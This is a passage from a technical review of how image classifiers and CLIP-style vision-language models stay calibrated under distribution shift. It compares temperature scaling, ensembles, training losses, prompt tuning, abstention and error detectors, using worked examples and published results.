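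The results would also help explain why confidence changes as it does. If confidence fell with accuracy under familiar blur but not under mosaics, the models would probably have learned to handle blur from their training images. If it fell under both but stayed high on misleading backgrounds, contrary evidence would be the likely cause of the difference. Recording the gap between the scores of the true label and its strongest rival would show whether the spread narrows under corruption and stays wide on misleading backgrounds, as in the two-label model. The same predictions would give the share of errors with a confidence of 0.9 or more.

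## What recalibration and abstention can repair

A model that is overconfident on hard images can be recalibrated, which changes the level of its confidence, or made to abstain when its confidence is low, which depends on how well its confidence ranks correct answers above errors. Success at one does not guarantee success at the other. *Intra-Class Probabilistic Embeddings for Uncertainty Estimation in Vision-Language Models* (Lin, Haghighat and colleagues, 2025) applied temperature scaling to a CLIP model on ImageNet-A, and the AUROC of the model's confidence stayed at 0.76.

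### One temperature for two kinds of image

Suppose a classifier chooses between two labels, and the gap between its two scores is 4 on every image, so its confidence is always 0.98. It is right on 90% of ordinary images and 60% of hard ones, and a tenth of the images are hard. For a group of images with accuracy $a$, the temperature that calibrates the classifier is $T = 4/\ln\frac{a}{1-a}$.

| Images used to fit the temperature | Temperature | Confidence | Overconfidence, ordinary images | Overconfidence, hard images |
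|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.98 | +0.08 | +0.38 |
| Ordinary | 1.8 | 0.90 | 0 | +0.30 |
| Hard | 9.9 | 0.60 | −0.30 | 0 |
| The mixture | 2.1 | 0.87 | −0.03 | +0.27 |

The temperature fitted on ordinary images removes only 8 of the 38 points of overconfidence on hard ones. The temperature that suits hard images makes the classifier 30 points underconfident on ordinary ones. Fitting on a mixture of ordinary and hard images gives zero average overconfidence only while hard images make up a tenth of the total. If they become half of it, the classifier is 12 points overconfident overall.

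A more flexible recalibration curve would not help. Both kinds of image start with a confidence of 0.98, so the curve gives both the same new value. Su and colleagues encountered this problem with unseen subtypes. For an underconfident model such as EVA, a temperature fitted on ordinary images can even worsen calibration on hard ones.

Real models usually have somewhat smaller score gaps on hard images than on ordinary ones, so a single temperature works better for them than in this example. Correcting the remaining miscalibration requires either another signal that separates hard images from ordinary ones or a change to the model itself.

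### Training losses and recalibration under realistic shifts

Roschewitz and colleagues compared five training losses and ten recalibration methods on eight tasks with realistic shifts. Two of the tasks include unseen subtypes, and four use medical images. None of the tasks isolates misleading backgrounds or unusual viewpoints, and none uses adversarially filtered images.

The losses included ordinary cross-entropy (the negative log-likelihood), label smoothing, and an entropy penalty, which rewards the network for spreading out its probabilities. The researchers fixed the strength of each in advance for all tasks, because a user cannot tune a loss on shifted images before they arrive. For networks trained from scratch, combining label smoothing with the entropy penalty gave the lowest raw ECE under shift on seven of the eight tasks. On the two subtype tasks, the ECE was half that of ordinary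 training. Neither technique was as consistent alone. Once the researchers recalibrated the trained networks, though, no loss was consistently better than cross-entropy.

The choice of images used for fitting mattered more than the choice of recalibration formula. Every method did better under shift when the researchers added unrelated images, close-up photographs of textures, at a rate of about one for every ten ordinary images. This helped even on chest X-rays and mammograms, which look nothing like the textures. Plain temperature scaling with these extra images did at least as well as energy-based calibration, a method designed for shifted data that computes a separate temperature for each image. Another such method, which adjusts the temperature by an image's distance from familiar ones, helped on mammograms, sometimes hurt on tissue slides and made little difference on several other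 tasks.

The unrelated images probably help by lowering confidence in general, since none of the task's labels fits them. The improvement sometimes came with worse results on familiar images, so a user who expects mostly ordinary images may not want it.

### What an ensemble adds

Averaging the probabilities of several networks adds a new signal, their disagreement. If three networks each give "dog" a probability of 0.90, the average is 0.90. If the third instead ranks "wolf" first and gives "dog" only 0.05, the average falls to 0.62. Roschewitz and colleagues built ensembles of three networks chosen at random from those they had trained. With every recalibration method, the ensembles were better calibrated under shift than their members.

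Recalibrating each network before averaging gave lower ECE on shifted images, while recalibrating the average gave lower ECE on familiar ones. A likely reason is that calibrated networks disagree on some familiar images too, so their average is slightly underconfident there. Under shift, this underconfidence offsets part of the drift towards overconfidence, but fitting a temperature to the average removes this offset. The texture images that helped single networks often made ensembles worse, perhaps because they lower confidence that averaging has already lowered.

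The study recommends starting from a large pretrained model whenever possible. A user who can use only one network should train it with ordinary cross-entropy, then fit a temperature on data that includes some unrelated images. If recalibration after training is impossible, label smoothing with the entropy penalty is the best substitute. A user who can use several networks should fit a temperature for each on ordinary images alone, then average the networks' predictions. Ensembles of fine-tuned pretrained models, recalibrated in this way, gave the best results overall.

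Ensembles can remain confidently wrong on images with spurious cues. If all the networks in an ensemble learned from similar photographs to associate beaches with seals, they will all label a cow on a beach a seal, and averaging their predictions will leave the confidence unchanged. The same problem arises on ImageNet-A to the extent that the networks make the same mistakes.

### Filtering out fine detail

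Two methods from 2026 change how the network is trained. *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes one that uses no images from the shifted collection. It is based on the idea that shifts mostly alter fine detail, such as grain and small-scale texture, which networks use as a shortcut. Late in training, the method therefore removes fine detail from a random share of the images. It cuts each of these images into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, expresses each block as a sum of coarse and fine wave patterns, and rounds the strengths of the patterns as JPEG compression does, which removes most of the fine ones.

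Filtering alone made networks underconfident on ordinary images. On clean CIFAR-10 it gave an ECE of 11.5%. To prevent this, Zhang and colleagues compute two gradients at each training step. The gradient $g$ comes from the main loss on filtered and unfiltered images together, and $h$ comes from a smooth version of ECE on unfiltered images only. Training moves the weights against the gradient, so if the two point in conflicting directions ($g \cdot h < 0$), a step against $g$ would increase the calibration error. The program then replaces $g$ with

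$$g' = g - \frac{g \cdot h}{\lVert h \rVert^2}\,h,$$

which removes the conflicting part. With $g = (3, -1)$ and $h = (0, 1)$, for example, the result is $(3, 0)$. A small enough step against $g'$ leaves the calibration error on ordinary images almost unchanged. With this correction, ECE on clean CIFAR-10 was 0.65%.

The method also uses a variant of focal loss as its main loss to discourage overconfidence. Focal loss gives less weight to examples the network already labels confidently. The table separates the effect of this loss from that of the rest of the method. Camelyon17 contains tissue slides from a new hospital, and Office-Home contains images of everyday objects in four visual styles, one of which is excluded from training.

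| ECE on shifted images (%) | Ordinary training | Focal-type loss alone | With filtering and gradient correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 23.5 | 16.2 | 9.0 |
| CIFAR-100-C | 41.2 | 10.0 | 8.5 |
| Camelyon17 | 12.2 | 2.7 | 2.4 |
| Office-Home | 36.5 | 22.9 | 20.4 |

The focal-type loss accounts for most of the new method's improvement, except on CIFAR-10-C. With a small pretrained vision transformer, the loss alone did slightly better under distribution shift than the full method on both CIFAR-100-C and Camelyon17. On Office-Home, ordinary training with temperature scaling had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 15.1%, lower than the new method without temperature scaling. Adding temperature scaling to the new method brought its ECE to 13.9%.

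Removing fine detail from an image should help most when the misleading cue is a fine texture, such as elephant skin on a cat. There is less reason to expect it to help with misleading backgrounds, such as sand and sea behind a cow, because these are still visible without the fine detail.

### Equal accuracy at equal confidence

The other method needs images from the new collection, though not their labels. Dong, Jiang and Yang (2026), in *Expectation Consistency Loss*, consider shifts in which the mix of images changes but the right label for any given image does not. Let $r(x)$ be the true probability that the model's answer on image $x$ is right. They show that top-label calibration carries over from the old collection to the new one exactly when, at every confidence $p$,

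$$E_{\text{old}}[\,r(X) \mid \hat{P} = p\,] = E_{\text{new}}[\,r(X) \mid \hat{P} = p\,].$$

The model must be right equally often, in both collections, on the images that receive a confidence of 0.9. This condition follows almost directly from the definition of calibration. The photographs in the two collections can look completely different, so a shift need not damage calibration. It does in the two-label example, because ordinary and hard images receive the same confidence while the model is right on 90% of the ordinary images and 60% of the hard ones.

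Dong and colleagues turn the condition into a training loss by giving the network a second output that estimates $r(x)$. They group images by confidence, compare the average estimate between old and new images in each group, and train the network to shrink the difference. Unlike temperature scaling, this method can give different confidences to images that previously had the same confidence.

The new calibration loss was tested on handwritten and photographed digits, on PACS (photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same classes), and on the shift from ImageNet photographs to sketches. In the last test, a large vision transformer had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 55.8% without recalibration and 53.7% with temperature scaling. The new loss reduced it to 12.9%, compared with 15.7% for the best earlier method. Training a calibration loss with the sketches' own labels gave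 an ECE of 1.5%.

Most of the remaining gap between 12.9% and 1.5% probably comes from the estimate of $r(x)$, which the network learns from old images. If the estimate relies on the same spurious cue as the classifier, it will score the cow on the beach as an easy image of a seal, and the loss will not correct the error. The condition is also an average over the new collection, so the model can satisfy it and remain overconfident on hard images if they make up a small part of the collection.

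### Why prompt tuning disturbs CLIP's calibration

Prompt tuning learns a caption made of vectors shared by all classes, so it changes the text vector of every class, including those absent from the labelled images, even though the training loss is computed only on the classes present in them.

Sharifdeen, Shamshad and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Calibrating Prompt Tuning of Vision-Language Models*, examined the gap between CLIP's top two label scores. Prompt tuning made the gap too small on the tuned classes, which left CLIP underconfident, and too large on held-out classes, which made it overconfident. A single temperature cannot correct both errors because they are in opposite directions.

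The method adds two penalties to the training loss. One penalises a small or inconsistent gap between the true label's score and the highest score among the wrong labels. The other keeps the average and spread of the tuned text vectors close to those of the original CLIP. The table gives the mean ECE over 11 datasets for a CLIP ViT-B/16 tuned with CoOp.

| | ECE, tuned classes (%) | ECE, held-out classes (%) |
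|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | 3.58 | 4.43 |
| CoOp | 6.35 | 12.45 |
| CoOp with temperature scaling | 2.96 | 9.45 |
| CoOp with both penalties | 2.93 | 4.79 |

On the tuned classes, the penalties did no better than temperature scaling. On held-out classes, they almost restored the calibration of zero-shot CLIP, which was also more accurate there than the tuned model (74.3% against 69.3%).

The improvement seems to come from the second penalty. For MaPLe, a method that tunes inputs to both of CLIP's encoders, the results on held-out classes of ten datasets average 6.15% with no penalty, 6.15% with the gap penalty alone and 4.48% with both. (The paper reports an average of 5.09% for the gap penalty alone, which does not match its values for the ten datasets.) It makes sense that the gap penalty alone doesn't help, because when the leading label is wrong, a wider gap only makes the model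 more confident in it.

Sharifdeen and colleagues also tested MaPLe on ImageNet-A. It labelled 68.31% of the images correctly, with an ECE of 2.52%. With the penalties, accuracy fell to 67.86% and ECE to 2.21%. These changes are small and may be due to chance. The initial ECE is more interesting because it was already low. By the bound used earlier for ConvNeXt, an ECE of 2.52% means that errors with a confidence of 0.9 or more make up at most about one image in eight. A tuned CLIP can therefore be close to calibrated on adversarially filtered photographs, at least on the classes in this test. It is unclear which classes those were, because the paper reports the same accuracy for "base" and "novel" classes.

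Test-time prompt tuning can improve accuracy while making calibration worse. It adjusts the caption for each test image, without labels, to concentrate CLIP's probabilities on fewer classes across several altered copies of the image. This rewards confidence whether or not the answer is right. *A-TPT* (Ahamed, Miriya Thanthrige and colleagues, 2025) reports that the method raised a CLIP ViT-B/16's accuracy on ImageNet from 66.7% to 69.0% and its ECE from 2.1% to 10.6%.

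One remedy pushes each class's text vector away from its nearest neighbour during tuning. ECE on ImageNet fell to 1.45%, but accuracy also fell, to 67.7%, which erased more than half of the accuracy gained from tuning. On shifted versions of ImageNet, the average ECE was 3.9%, compared with 4.9% for the best earlier method of the same kind. The case for spreading the vectors apart rests mainly on a correlation among fixed captions for one dataset. Captions whose class vectors lay further apart tended to have lower ECE, but in the published examples they also tended to be more accurate.

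### How much abstention can gain

Suppose a classifier would classify 700 of 1,000 hard images correctly, which is about the accuracy of MaPLe on ImageNet-A, but answers only for the 500 on which it is most confident. The table is based on the assumption that its confidence, on a suitable scale, is normally distributed for both right and wrong answers, with the same spread but a lower mean for wrong answers. The distance between the two means determines the AUROC.

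| AUROC | Errors among the 500 answers | Error rate | Share of images it can answer at a 5% error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 150 | 30% | none |
| 0.69 | 94 | 19% | under 1% |
| 0.76 | 71 | 14% | 9% |
| 0.88 | 35 | 7% | 41% |
| 1.00 | 0 | 0% | 74% |

At an AUROC of 0.50, discarding half of the images does not reduce the error rate. At 0.76, the value for CLIP on ImageNet-A, it halves the error rate to 14%, but reaching 5% would require discarding 91% of the images. In Lin and colleagues' results, a threshold low enough to keep 95% of CLIP's right answers on ImageNet-A also let through 78% of its wrong ones.

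The user must also choose the threshold, and a threshold chosen on ordinary photographs may give a much higher error rate on hard ones. In the two-label example at the start, the classifier is equally confident on both kinds of image, so no threshold can separate them.

How well a model's confidence separates its errors from its correct answers depends partly on how it was trained. Galil and colleagues compared 523 ImageNet classifiers and found that distillation, in which one network is trained to reproduce another's probabilities, gave consistently better uncertainty estimates than ordinary training or pretraining on a larger dataset. They tested networks available by 2023 on ordinary ImageNet photographs.

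### An error detector that fails on ImageNet-A

Users can also leave a model unchanged and compute a separate score to detect its mistakes. Lin and colleagues built such a detector for CLIP and SigLIP. For each class, they run labelled training photographs through the image encoder, compress the resulting vectors to 128 numbers, and fit a normal distribution to them. When CLIP labels a new image "husky", the detector calculates how well the image fits the distribution for huskies compared with those for all other classes. It then averages this value with CLIP's confidence. The detector doesn't change the label. It works with as few as ten photographs per class.

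On ordinary ImageNet photographs, the detector raised the AUROC for a CLIP ViT-B/32 from 0.81 to 0.88. The next table shows results for a ViT-B/16 on other images, with class distributions still taken from ImageNet's training photographs. The simpler version ignores correlations between the 128 numbers.

| Test images | CLIP's confidence, AUROC | Detector, AUROC | Simpler version, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
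| ImageNet-V2 | 0.813 | 0.862 | 0.853 |
| ImageNet-C | 0.815 | 0.825 | 0.835 |
| ImageNet-A | 0.761 | 0.688 | 0.703 |

The detector clearly helped on the mild shift and helped slightly on corrupted images, but on ImageNet-A it was worse than CLIP's confidence at separating errors from correct answers. In the abstention example, that difference raises the error rate among answered images from 14% to 19%. Another detector, TrustVLM, which compares each image with a single average vector per class, did even worse on ImageNet-A, with an AUROC of 0.643.

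Lin and colleagues attribute the failure to the large shift between ImageNet and ImageNet-A. A more specific reason may be that the filtering removed the photographs a ResNet-50 recognised, which were presumably the more typical ones. Even the ImageNet-A images that CLIP classifies correctly therefore tend to show unusual members of their class, and the detector lowers the scores of those correct answers. A picture with a hummingbird feeder but no hummingbird may also fit the distribution for hummingbirds well, because many of the training photographs contain feeders, and the detector then supports the wrong label.
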